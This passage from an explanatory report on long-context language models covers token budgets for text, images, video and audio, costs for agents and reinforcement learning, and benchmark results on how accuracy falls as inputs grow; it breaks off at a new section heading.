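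Current windows are far too short for that if the record consists of screenshots. Epoch AI assumes 250 tokens per image and two images a second, or 500 tokens a second. At that rate, a million tokens cover about half an hour of computer use. Ten million would cover five and a half hours, and ten billion would cover about eight months of continuous use, or nearly three years of eight-hour working days. Text is much more compact. Epoch AI supposes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute, which adds 60,000 tokens. Rounded up to 100,000 tokens a day, the total is about 36 million a year.

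The main objection is that much of what an experienced worker knows is tacit, such as a sense of which approach is likely to fail, and a text summary loses most of it. Epoch AI accepts some of this but replies that larger windows need less summarizing. It also suggests that a model could use idle time to review its recent work and connect what it has learned. Researchers could also train a KV cache directly to hold knowledge, it suggests, which might store more than text does.

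Another objection is that models already misuse the context they have. In Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a small vending-machine business, some models lost large sums long before their context windows were full. Users notice that a model can fixate on an early mistake in a long conversation, so they start a new chat. Epoch AI proposes more training on long tasks, which it credits for part of the success of OpenAI's Deep Research. The test with the Kalamang grammar book partly supports both sides, because the model learned from its context, but mostly from the example sentences.

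Even if models can learn on the job by keeping a long history in context, doing so would be expensive. At Fable 5.2's cached price, reading a context of 36 million tokens would cost $7.20 a turn, or about $1,440 for a 200-turn task, and reading ten billion tokens would cost $2,000 a turn. No leading model accepts contexts of either size. Learning this way therefore depends on models that can hold a long history without consulting all of it at every step. A company would also have to record its employees' meetings, messages and screens before a model could learn from them. For now, agents that work for days rely on compaction and notes, which store much less but are cheap.

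### Why reasoning and reinforcement learning need long contexts

Models that reason before they answer produce much of their own context. In Zhu and colleagues' data, reasoning made up 41% of the tokens that Codex wrote. On recent Claude models, the reasoning from earlier turns stays in the context by default, so the model rereads it on every later turn, billed at the cached price.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train such models, adds to the demand. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Epoch AI lists several reasons this takes long contexts. Harder tasks take longer attempts, and training has to process each attempt in full. Judging a long answer can also take a long chain of reasoning. Developers also have models generate practice tasks and simulated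 tools, and richer ones need longer exchanges.

Long tasks also give feedback less often, so the model needs more attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have only a 63% chance of producing a success to learn from. If each attempt were a 200-turn session like the one above, rereading the histories in a hundred attempts at a single task would cost about $1,500 at list prices, and training runs use many thousands of tasks. Developers pay their own computing costs rather than list prices, but the amount of computation grows in the same way.

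Time is also a limit. Noam Brown, a researcher quoted by Epoch AI, points out that experiments go much more slowly when a model takes three hours to respond. Researchers can run several experiments at once, but they often need the results of one before they can design the next. If the tasks take weeks, each test of a new training method takes weeks too.

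## How do images, video and audio become long sequences?

A model converts images, video and audio into lists of numbers like those it uses for words. Each screenshot in the history of an agent that operates a computer takes up tokens, as does each page of a scanned contract and each second of a recorded meeting. Cutting the input into smaller pieces preserves more detail but makes the sequence longer, and the number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of that length.

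### Cutting a picture into patches

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue light. The model's vision encoder cuts the grid into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels on a side (Schild and de Melo, 2026, *Can't Find Waldo*). A patch of 16 × 16 pixels contains 768 numbers. The encoder multiplies them by a learned table to get one list of numbers for the patch, adds information about the patch's position, and runs several layers of attention over all the patches. The language model then processes the results as tokens, alongside the words of the question.

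A picture of *w* × *h* pixels with patches *p* pixels wide gives

n = (w × h) / p²

patches, so doubling both sides quadruples *n*. A picture has no reading order, so the encoder usually compares each patch with all the others, later ones included. That takes n² comparisons instead of the n²/2 that text needs, and quadrupling *n* multiplies them by 16.

| Picture | Patches of 16 pixels | Comparisons per head in each layer |
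|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 16,384 | 268 million |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |

The largest picture has about 17 million pixels, which is ordinary for a phone camera. It has 16 times as many patches as the smallest, so attention makes 256 times as many comparisons. At one token per patch, the picture would take up as much context as two thirds of the first Harry Potter book.

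### How many tokens current models spend on a picture

Services avoid most of this growth by using larger blocks and by shrinking large pictures. Anthropic counts one token for each block of 28 × 28 pixels, according to its documentation page *Vision*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and multiplies the count by 1.2. Both blocks are twice as wide as the usual patch sizes. Gemini instead limits the number of tokens per picture, and Google's *Media resolution* lists the limit for each setting.

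| Model and setting | 1,024 × 1,024 | 4,096 × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1,369 | 1,521 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,369 | 4,761 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 308 | 308 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1,229 | 3,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, original (default) | 1,229 | 19,661 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, low | 280 | 280 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, medium | 560 | 560 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, high (default) | 1,120 | 1,120 |
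| Gemini 3 and 4, ultra high | 2,240 | 2,240 |

*Claude and GPT figures calculated from the companies' rules. Gemini figures are maximums.*

A recent Claude model shrinks the larger picture to 1,932 pixels on a side to stay under its limit of 4,784 tokens. GPT-6 Astra keeps every pixel by default, but the service rejects a picture that needs more than 30,000 blocks. The limits have risen over time. Anthropic more than tripled the number of pixels its models accept when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

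An image of a page can take fewer tokens than the text on it. Gemini uses 560 tokens for a PDF page by default, so the 40-page contract from the retrieval example would take 22,400 tokens as page images, compared with about 27,000 as text.

### How small can a detail be?

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) measured how large text in a picture must be for seven models to read it. Each test picture showed a random five-character code on a plain gray background, with a red ring around it to make it easy to find. Vohra and Xu varied the size of the letters and the background, and recorded the letter height at which each model read half the codes correctly. The table below gives these heights in pixels of the original picture, with a column for each picture width.

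| Model and setting | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ultra high | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |

On small pictures, the models could read letters four or five pixels tall under all of these settings. On the largest pictures, most settings required letters about three times that height, mainly because the service had shrunk the picture. Claude's two size limits allowed a direct check of this explanation. On the largest pictures, the newer limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older one, and with the newer limit Sonnet could read letters 1.78 times smaller.

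The researchers then asked 601 questions about small objects in real photographs. They sent each photo whole, or as an overview plus four or nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. In a third version, the "two-step zoom", the model looked at the photo, named the region it needed and then received that region at full sharpness along with the overview. These are the percentages of correct answers:

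| Model | Whole photo | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

Sol scored low on whole photos mostly because the service refused 215 of the 601. Sol answered 79.0% correctly on the rest. For Gemini, tiles helped much more than the highest resolution setting, which added 3.7 points. The zoom used about 40% as many image tokens as the tiles.

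Tiles also helped when the service hadn't shrunk the photos. They raised Sonnet's score by 5.3 points on the 304 photos it received at full size. A small object fills more of a tile than of a whole photo, which seems to make it easier for the model to use.

A user can't always tell that a detail is missing. Vohra and Xu looked at the questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photo. Claude and Gemini each admitted in about half of these cases that they couldn't tell. Gemini was confident in all the rest, so it gave confident wrong answers in 43% to 48% of the cases, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude.

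### Documents, charts and screens

More tokens also help with document pages, even when a search has already found the right page. In *Loud and Clear*, Jo, Jang and Mo (2026) gave a model the pages that contained the answers to 1,623 questions and varied only how many image tokens it could use per question. Accuracy rose from 65.7% with 1,000 tokens to 81.0% with 32,000. Some of the gain came from sharper images. But when the researchers shrank every page to the same resolution and then enlarged it, accuracy still rose with the number of tokens, although enlarging the pages added no information.

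Google, by contrast, says in its advice for Gemini that quality on documents usually stops improving at about 560 tokens a page. Both may be right, because Google is describing standard documents, while Jo and colleagues' questions often depend on a small region of a crowded page.

For charts, the evidence about resolution is less direct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a score of 75.8% on ChartMuseum, which tests visual reasoning about charts, and 89.7% when the model could run Python code. On CharXiv, which uses charts from scientific papers, Python raised the score from 80.5% to 89.9%. Code lets a model enlarge part of a chart, but also lets it measure and calculate, so these gains don't show how much resolution matters on its own.

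Screens are harder in a different way, because the model must pick the right button among many similar ones. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with large screenshots of professional software, the model has to locate a control that takes up on average less than 0.1% of the screen. *AdaGround* (2026) enlarged the whole screenshot to four times its area, which used 2.2 times as many tokens and raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, a gain that could easily be chance. Cropping to the right part of the screen, without enlarging it, added 8.1 points. On a test with simpler screens, the same cropping lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, because a crop also removes surroundings the model may need.

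*GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model crop in several steps, choosing what to look at next each time. Claude Opus 4.7's score on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 57.4% to 82.3%, and GPT-5.5's from 74.8% to 87.9%. The method also gives the model a list of the text and controls that other software has detected on the screen, so closer views explain only part of the gain. The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. Anthropic reports 79.5% for Opus 4.7 without tools at maximum reasoning effort, which leaves much less room for improvement than 57.4%.

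Extra tokens can also lower accuracy, though the effect seems small. Schild and de Melo placed pictures on larger white backgrounds, which added tokens but no content. Accuracy fell by at most 10% in the mostly older models they tested, and barely at all in models that read pictures at their original size. Padding only one side lowered accuracy more, even though it added fewer tokens, probably because the models had rarely seen such long, narrow pictures in training.

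### Gigapixel pathology slides

Some of the largest images in regular use are microscope scans of tissue, which pathologists examine for cancer. *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data* (Xu, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports slides with as many as 70,121 tiles of 256 × 256 pixels, or 4.6 billion pixels. Cut into 16-pixel patches, a slide of that size would be 18 million tokens, too many for a million-token context window. Full attention over them would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ comparisons per head in each layer.

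Prov-GigaPath, the model the paper introduces, works in two stages. A tile encoder with about a billion parameters reduces each tile separately to a single list of numbers. A second network, the slide encoder, then treats each tile as one token. Comparing patches only within their own tiles takes 4.6 billion comparisons, and comparing all the tiles with one another would take another 4.9 billion. The total is about 34,000 times smaller than the number needed for full attention over the patches.

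Prov-GigaPath further reduces the computation in the second stage with dilated attention, which compares each tile closely with nearby tiles and with distant ones only at regular gaps. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of tiles.

Xu and colleagues trained the model on 171,189 slides from Providence, a US hospital network. It had the best score on 25 of 26 tasks, such as identifying cancer subtypes and predicting mutations, and was clearly better than the next-best model on 18. To test whether the whole-slide view mattered, they replaced the slide encoder with a simple weighted average of the tiles, and cancer subtyping became significantly worse.

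However, *TICON* (2025) cites an extensive comparison in which weighted averaging did better than networks that relate the tiles to one another. One possible explanation is that a slide encoder needs to learn from a great many slides before it is useful. When Xu and colleagues replaced their trained slide encoder with one that had random starting values, the subtyping score fell from 0.903 to 0.886, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

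The successor, GigaPath-Flash, has a tile encoder with 22 million parameters, trained to imitate the original. Usuyama, Valanarasu and colleagues (2026), in *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash*, compared it with other models on two public tests. The prostate score measures agreement with the reference grades, and the brain score is the accuracy averaged over 30 tumor types. The computation shown is for a slide of 31,469 tiles.

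| Model | Uses a slide encoder | Trillion operations per slide | Prostate cancer grades | Brain tumor types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prov-GigaPath | yes | 14,367 | 0.965 | 0.741 |
| PRISM | yes | 10,537 | 0.945 | 0.704 |
| TITAN | yes | 4,290 | 0.942 | 0.757 |
| GigaPath-Flash | yes | 290 | 0.947 | 0.705 |
| UNI2-h | no | 11,673 | 0.939 | 0.678 |
| Kaiko-S | no | 290 | 0.934 | 0.542 |

GigaPath-Flash keeps 97% of Prov-GigaPath's average score with a fiftieth of the computation. It uses almost exactly as much computation as Kaiko-S, which has no slide encoder, so nearly all of it goes to encoding the tiles. Relating 31,469 tiles to one another takes very little computation once each tile is a single token. The scores come from one run per model, so small differences between them mean little.

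The drawback of this design is that the tile encoder discards detail before the slide encoder processes anything. GigaPath-Flash reduces almost 200,000 color values per tile to 384 numbers, and the slide encoder can't recover a detail that those numbers omit.

### Reading video

A video is a series of frames, so its token count is the number of frames times the tokens per frame. CalcFuel's *Multimodal Payload Estimator* lists 258 tokens a frame and one frame a second for Gemini 1.5, Google's 2024 model. At that rate, an hour of video takes 258 × 3,600 = 928,800 tokens, which nearly fills a million-token window. Gemini 3 and 4 use 70 tokens a frame by default, or 280 at the high setting. Sound adds 25 tokens a second.

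| Tokens per frame | One hour, pictures only | One hour with sound | Longest video in a window of 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 258 (Gemini 1.5) | 928,800 | 1,018,800 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| 70 (current default) | 252,000 | 342,000 | 3 hours 4 minutes |
| 280 (current high) | 1,008,000 | 1,098,000 | 57 minutes |

With full attention, cutting each frame from 258 tokens to 70 reduces the comparisons for an hour of video frames nearly 14-fold. But each token then has to represent a larger area, about 172 × 172 pixels in a frame of 1,920 × 1,080. Google says 70 tokens per frame are enough for recognizing and describing most actions, and recommends 280 for videos with a lot of text or small details.

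Claude and GPT-6 Astra accept still pictures, so a developer has to send a video as separate frames. A request can include up to 600 pictures for Claude models with a million-token window and 1,500 for OpenAI's, which is enough for 10 and 25 minutes of video at one frame a second.

Google tested much longer videos in its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5. It joined seven copies of a documentary about the Go program AlphaGo into a 10.5-hour video, about 9.9 million tokens, and added a line of text with a secret word to a single frame. The model found the word, which shows that it could use a frame from anywhere in a very long video. But looking up one conspicuous detail is easier than understanding a plot or comparing scenes hours apart. In the same report, the model's answers to questions about hour-long videos improved as it saw more frames.

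For long videos, Google now also offers a mode that works like an agent searching a codebase. According to TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, the model moves along the timeline and loads only the frames, sound and transcript it needs. This can save many tokens on a long recording, but like other kinds of search, it can miss relevant material. Speech is easy to locate in a transcript, but the model may never load the frames that show a silent event in the background.

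### Why generating video is harder than reading it

A model that answers questions about a video can skip most frames and use the rest at low resolution, but a model that generates a video has to produce every frame in full detail and keep the frames consistent with one another.

In many video generators, a compression network turns each block of 8 × 8 pixels over four frames into one short list of numbers, and the generator then combines these lists in 2 × 2 groups. One token therefore covers 16 × 16 pixels over four frames. At 1,280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames a second, a video takes 21,600 tokens a second, or about 1.3 million a minute. That is about 309 times the 70 tokens Gemini uses to read a second of video.

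Most such generators start from random noise and remove it gradually over many passes, and every pass runs attention over all the tokens. With 50 passes and full attention, generating one minute of video would need about 2,600 times as many comparisons per head and layer as reading an hour of video at Gemini's default rate.

A model can generate a long video as a series of short clips, each starting from the end of the last, so that computation grows in proportion to the video's length. But the early clips are no longer in the model's context, so a character who leaves the room and returns two minutes later may be wearing a different coat. Small errors also build up, because each clip inherits those of the previous one.

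### Audio

Speech recordings for computer processing commonly store 16,000 measurements of the sound wave, or samples, per second. An hour contains 57.6 million samples, which would fill more than 50 context windows of a million tokens if each sample were a token. Gemini uses 25 tokens per second of audio, so an hour takes 90,000 tokens, about as many as the first Harry Potter book.

In a common design, software measures the strength of the sound at about a hundred pitches every 10 milliseconds, and the first layers of a network merge every four consecutive sets of measurements into one token. Each token then stands for 40 milliseconds of sound, or 640 samples. Full attention over the tokens takes about 410,000 times fewer comparisons than full attention over the samples.

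A transcript is shorter still. At 125 words a minute, an hour of speech has 7,500 words, or about 10,000 tokens, a ninth as many as the audio. A plain transcript leaves out who is speaking, their tone, hesitations and background noise.

Many transcription systems process recordings in short pieces. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, works on 30 seconds at a time, so an hour becomes 120 pieces. Attention within the pieces takes 120 times fewer comparisons than attention over the whole hour, and a service can transcribe the pieces in parallel. But a boundary can fall in the middle of a word. Each piece is also processed without the context of the others, so an unusual name that a speaker spells out in the second minute may be transcribed wrongly in the fiftieth, and the software has to work out separately which voices in different pieces belong to the same person.

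Google's Gemini 1.5 report compared the two approaches on 15-minute recordings using the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Model | 30-second pieces | Whole recording at once |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 7.3% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | | 5.5% |

The older models did much worse on whole recordings because they were trained on short ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat both on uncut recordings, but it was a newer and stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the longer context. Fifteen minutes of audio is also only about 22,500 tokens.

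Current windows hold far more audio. At 25 tokens a second, 1,048,576 tokens cover about 11 hours and 40 minutes. Output limits also restrict transcription in one pass. A transcript of the full recording would take about 117,000 tokens, close to the 128,000 that GPT-6 Astra can write in one answer, and many models allow less. At the 74 tokens a second measured for OpenAI's Codex, writing it would take about 26 minutes.

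### Ways to spend fewer tokens

Pooling replaces a group of neighboring tokens with their average. Averaging each two-by-two square leaves a quarter of the tokens and a sixteenth of the comparisons between them. Suppose one of the four patches contains a small red warning light, so its token has an 8 at some position where the other three have 0. The average is 2, so the language model receives a weaker signal, and the light's position within the square is lost. Text loses detail in the same way when several letters are combined into one token.

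Other methods remove tokens instead of averaging them. Jo and colleagues describe the earlier methods FastV and SparseVLM, which use attention weights to decide which image tokens to drop, and VisionZip, which drops some tokens and merges others. If the choice depends on the user's question, it may be wrong for the next one. For example, if a user asks about the people in a photo and then about a street sign behind them, a cache with only the tokens kept for the first question could be missing the sign.

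Models can also use more tokens only where a question needs them. *CARES* (2025) chooses a resolution for each question and keeps most of the accuracy of full resolution with much less computation, whereas shrinking every picture loses accuracy. It is hard to know in advance how much detail a question needs. Vohra and Xu tested a rule that sent tiles only if the service's shrinking would make a 16-pixel detail unreadable. It missed almost all the benefit of tiles for Claude and Gemini. A better rule for Claude was to send the whole photo first and tile it only if the answer was uncertain. This came within 1.4 points of always using tiles, with 62% to 70% of the image tokens. It worked less well for Gemini, whose wrong answers were often confident.

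The simplest way to shorten a video is to drop frames. Sampling one frame a second from a video of 25 frames a second discards 96% of them. A lasting change, such as a new score or a traffic light turning red, will still appear. An event that lasts 0.4 seconds, such as a foul or a move in a card trick, has a 40% chance of appearing in a sampled frame. Even then, a single frame may not show which way something was moving.

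Attention within local windows keeps every token but compares each patch only with the patches in its window. In the 4,096 × 4,096 picture, windows of 16 × 16 patches reduce the comparisons from 4.3 billion to 16.8 million per head and layer, as many as full attention makes on the 1,024 × 1,024 picture. With a fixed window size, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the area of the picture.

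Local windows make it harder to process anything that crosses a window boundary, such as a long line in a chart or a table heading far above the numbers it labels. Designers can shift the windows between layers so that information gradually crosses the boundaries, or add a few layers of full attention. Local windows reduce computation only in the vision encoder. Unless the model also pools or drops tokens, the language model still processes all 65,536.

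## How well do models use what they are given?

A model that accepts a million tokens may still miss the one sentence that answers a question. Researchers measure how often this happens by keeping the task the same and changing only the amount of text around it.

### The needle test

The best-known test hides a fact, the needle, in a long stretch of unrelated text, the haystack. In Greg Kamradt's 2023 version, the needle was the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the haystack consisted of essays by the investor Paul Graham. The tester picks the length of the text and the depth of the needle. For example, at 100,000 tokens and a depth of 25%, the needle comes after the first 25,000 tokens. The tester asks the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco is, then repeats the question at other lengths and depths.

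This is an easy task for attention. The question and the needle share several words, and little else in the essays resembles either, so the query matches few keys strongly. By 2025 leading models had nearly perfect scores, according to Chroma, which sells a database for embedding search.

### Harder tests

MRCR tests whether a model can pick out one passage from several similar ones. The model receives a long conversation in which a user has asked for many short pieces of writing, including, for example, eight poems about tapirs. The final request is for the third of these poems. Searching for "tapir" would find all eight, so the model has to keep track of their order and copy out the right one. Software scores how closely the copy matches the original, so a score of 90% is an average similarity, not the share of answers that were correct.

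NoLiMa removes the words shared by the question and the needle, the sentence the model must find. For example, the needle might be "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question "Which character has been to Dresden?" To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. In the original 2025 test, GPT-4o scored 98.1% at 1,000 tokens and 69.7% at 32,000.

RULER, from 2024, has 13 tasks of four kinds: retrieval, multi-step tracing, aggregation and question answering (Mai and Attia, 2025, *HELM Long Context*). In a tracing task, the text might set one variable to 12345, then thousands of tokens later set a second variable equal to the first, and so on. The model has to name every variable that ends up with the value 12345. In an aggregation task, it has to find the most frequent words in a long list. Oolong, one of the tests that Zhang and colleagues gave to recursive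 language models, is harder because the model must classify each entry before counting.

LongBench v2 is closer to ordinary reading. It has 503 four-option multiple-choice questions about real documents, conversations and code, with texts from 8,000 to two million words. Human experts with 15 minutes per question got 53.7% right, and the best model when the benchmark was released in late 2024 got 57.7%. Guessing would give 25%.

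### "Lost in the Middle" and "Context Rot"

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues published *Lost in the Middle*, the first widely known evidence that how well models use information depends on where it appears in the input. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. With 20 passages, about 4,000 tokens, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages it answered 56.1% correctly, slightly more than when the right passage came tenth.

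*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as less pronounced in modern models. But *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers, still did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle of a text of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. On a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa and two other tests, their accuracy also fell as the text grew.

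*Context Rot* (Chroma, 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Accuracy fell as the input grew longer, even though each task was kept equally hard. It fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. Adding one sentence that looked like the needle but gave a wrong answer lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. Models did better when the sentences of the haystack were in random order than when they formed coherent essays.

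In an experiment by Chroma, models answered questions about past conversations, using either the full record of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant part, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Models also became unreliable at copying long inputs. When asked to reproduce a text made of one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it, they lost count or wrote other text. Chroma sells an alternative to long inputs, so it had an interest in the result, but later tests by other researchers found similar declines.

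### Needle scores in late 2026

On looking up similar needles, the best models have improved very quickly. These are scores on the second version of MRCR with eight needles, the hardest setting in common use:

| Model | Input length | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 512K to 1M | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512K to 1M | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 512K to 1M | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1M | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1M | 24.5 |

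The scores for Astra and Sol come from OpenAI's announcement of Astra in September 2026, and the other three come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), an article from March. The Claude and Gemini models are older than Astra, and OpenAI gives no scores for their successors, so the table doesn't rank the companies. OpenAI's best score at the longest lengths rose by about 60 points in half a year. At 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, Astra scored 100.0% and Sol 91.5%. OpenAI reports the best result across all reasoning settings, so a user who chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results.

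Older tests no longer separate strong models. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls RULER largely saturated for them, but not the part of Oolong that it used. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, lists its general long-context test, AA-LCR, among the legacy evaluations in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which now includes a test on medical records and reasoning.

### Connecting and counting

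Accuracy still falls with length when the answer depends on many parts of the input. GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, fills the context with a list of links between thousands of points. Some questions ask which points link directly to a given point. Others ask which points lie a certain number of steps away, so the model has to follow the links from the starting point, then the links from each point it reaches, and so on. Agentpedia, a guide for developers, quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on direct links. On following steps, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million.

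Performance falls much earlier when a model has to follow a value that keeps changing. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, in which a model has to give the final values of variables that go through up to 64,000 assignments. Its four kinds of problem are derived from the same source sequences so that they have the same number of variables and assignments.

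| What the assignments do | Example | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Set a value that never changes | x = 4 | strong |
| Replace a value with a new one | x = 4, later x = 2 | strong |
| Change a value by adding to it | x = x + 5 | at chance by 10K to 64K tokens |
| Swap the values of two variables | x, y = y, x | at chance by 10K to 64K tokens |

The gap between the second and third rows comes from how many assignments the model must find. If every assignment replaces the old value, the model needs only the latest one, as in a needle test. If the assignments add to the value, the model needs every addition since the value was last set outright, and missing one makes the answer wrong.

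In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between finding facts and tracking changes, using more varied tasks. The models had to follow balls under shuffled cups, count coins that moved between piles, keep track of orders in a market, and reconstruct a code file after a series of edits. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and others found facts almost perfectly, but on the cups, coins and orders they often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing.

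These conditions were harsh, since the instructions told models not to solve the tasks with code and reasoning models got 16,000 extra tokens to think in. A 128,000-token list of swaps is far too long to write out step by step in that space. One Qwen model tried to do so and ran out of tokens before it could answer. Yen and colleagues doubled the allowance to 32,000 tokens for some models and found little further improvement, but even that is short for such a list.

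Another group of tasks required models to learn a pattern, such as a chess player's habits, from a record of past games. Some models improved at moderate lengths, but most then got worse, even though more games should make the pattern easier to learn. When asked to predict market movements, GPT-OSS-120B found two examples in which the answer matched the last number in the data, and applied that rule without checking it against the rest.

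*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 11 models on documents at three input lengths. Their scores fell by an average of 23.9 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. The drop was largest on questions that required combining information across documents, where Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93.1% to 60.7%. The newest closed models might decline less.

Some of this difficulty lies in the counting. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), models that had to work out totals from the full records and then reason about them scored at most 36.2% on 174 tasks. A Qwen model that was given the correct totals scored 93.0% on a set of 3,969 tasks. The task sets differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the model was much better at reasoning from totals than at producing them.

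Harder questions can also lower a model's performance when the input stays the same length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic texts at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. Several strong models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on the easier questions, but their scores all fell sharply as the questions got harder.

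### Why accuracy falls

One proposed cause is position encoding, the way a model represents the order of its tokens. Most models rotate the numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place, so that the score between two tokens reflects how far apart they are. A model trained on short texts has never compared tokens 100,000 places apart. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*, a 2023 paper from Meta, described a remedy: divide the positions of a 32,000-token text by 16, so that they fall within the 2,000 or so that the model was trained on. After at most a thousand further training steps, the model could handle the longer text, whereas without the change its predictions broke down soon after the old limit. This is good evidence that position encoding contributes to the collapse beyond the trained length, but it doesn't explain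 why accuracy slips at lengths well inside it.

Another proposed cause is that models see few long examples in training, since long sequences take more computation per token. StateBench tests this by training small models from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. On the easier problems, an ordinary attention model with rotary position encoding kept its accuracy up to about ten times the trained length. One with no position encoding failed on any sequence longer than those in training. Trained on the same data, models built on a form of linear attention stayed accurate up to 64,000 assignments on every kind of problem except swaps. Training on short examples therefore hurts accuracy on longer ones, but how much depends on the model's design.

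The same researchers also tested models of up to 7 billion parameters that others might build on. These were trained on ordinary text of up to 8,000 tokens, then on some of up to 64,000. When values were replaced over time, accuracy fell slightly as inputs approached 8,000 tokens and noticeably beyond that.

Later training to follow instructions or to reason also seems to affect how well models use long inputs. Yen and colleagues compared open models with the base versions they came from, which had not had this training. The base versions usually did as well or better on the study's tasks. Two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-30B, did much worse than their base versions, partly because they ran out of tokens for reasoning.

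The third suspect is distraction, and it has an arithmetic side. The weights in attention always add up to 1, so every added token takes a share. Suppose the needle has a score of 8 and every other token a score of 0. Raising e to these scores gives 2,981 for the needle and 1 for each other token:

| Other tokens | Needle's weight |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

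Similar text makes this worse. Ten look-alike tokens with a score of 7 would together get 3.7 times the needle's weight. With 1,000 other tokens, they would cut the needle's share from 75% to 20%, and most of the information that reached the next layer would come from the wrong sentences. Real models have many heads and can learn much larger gaps between scores, so the effect isn't inevitable.

Ye and colleagues tested how well Qwen3-8B, a small model, could follow a path through a list of links, one link at a time. Its accuracy per step fell from nearly perfect to about 20% at 32,000 tokens. A small group of attention heads, 1% to 2% of the total, specialize in finding relevant text. These heads still ranked the right link among the top 5% in most steps, but the weight they gave it shrank as the list grew, and accuracy fell along with it. The model had in a sense located the link, but gave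 it too little weight to use it.

They then used those heads to pick out the relevant tokens and raised these tokens' attention scores in all heads. This multiplies each chosen token's share before the weights are normalized. In the invented example, a factor of ten at 100,000 tokens would bring the needle back to 23%, as if the text were a tenth as long. Without new training, the change improved Qwen3-8B's scores on MRCR and LongBench v2 at 128,000 tokens by up to 25% in relative terms. This is the most direct evidence for dilution, because changing the weights improved the answers. The gain was partial, though, and they tested only small and medium open models.

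Distraction also occurs in inputs too short for position encoding or a lack of long training examples to be the cause. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions that required connecting two facts fell from 57.5% to 30.5% as irrelevant text lengthened the input from 256 tokens to 2,048. On questions that needed a single passage, its accuracy fell only from 63.5% to 57.0%. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and each figure is based on 200 questions, but a drop of 27 points is too large to be chance.

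### Does a high needle score predict success on real tasks?

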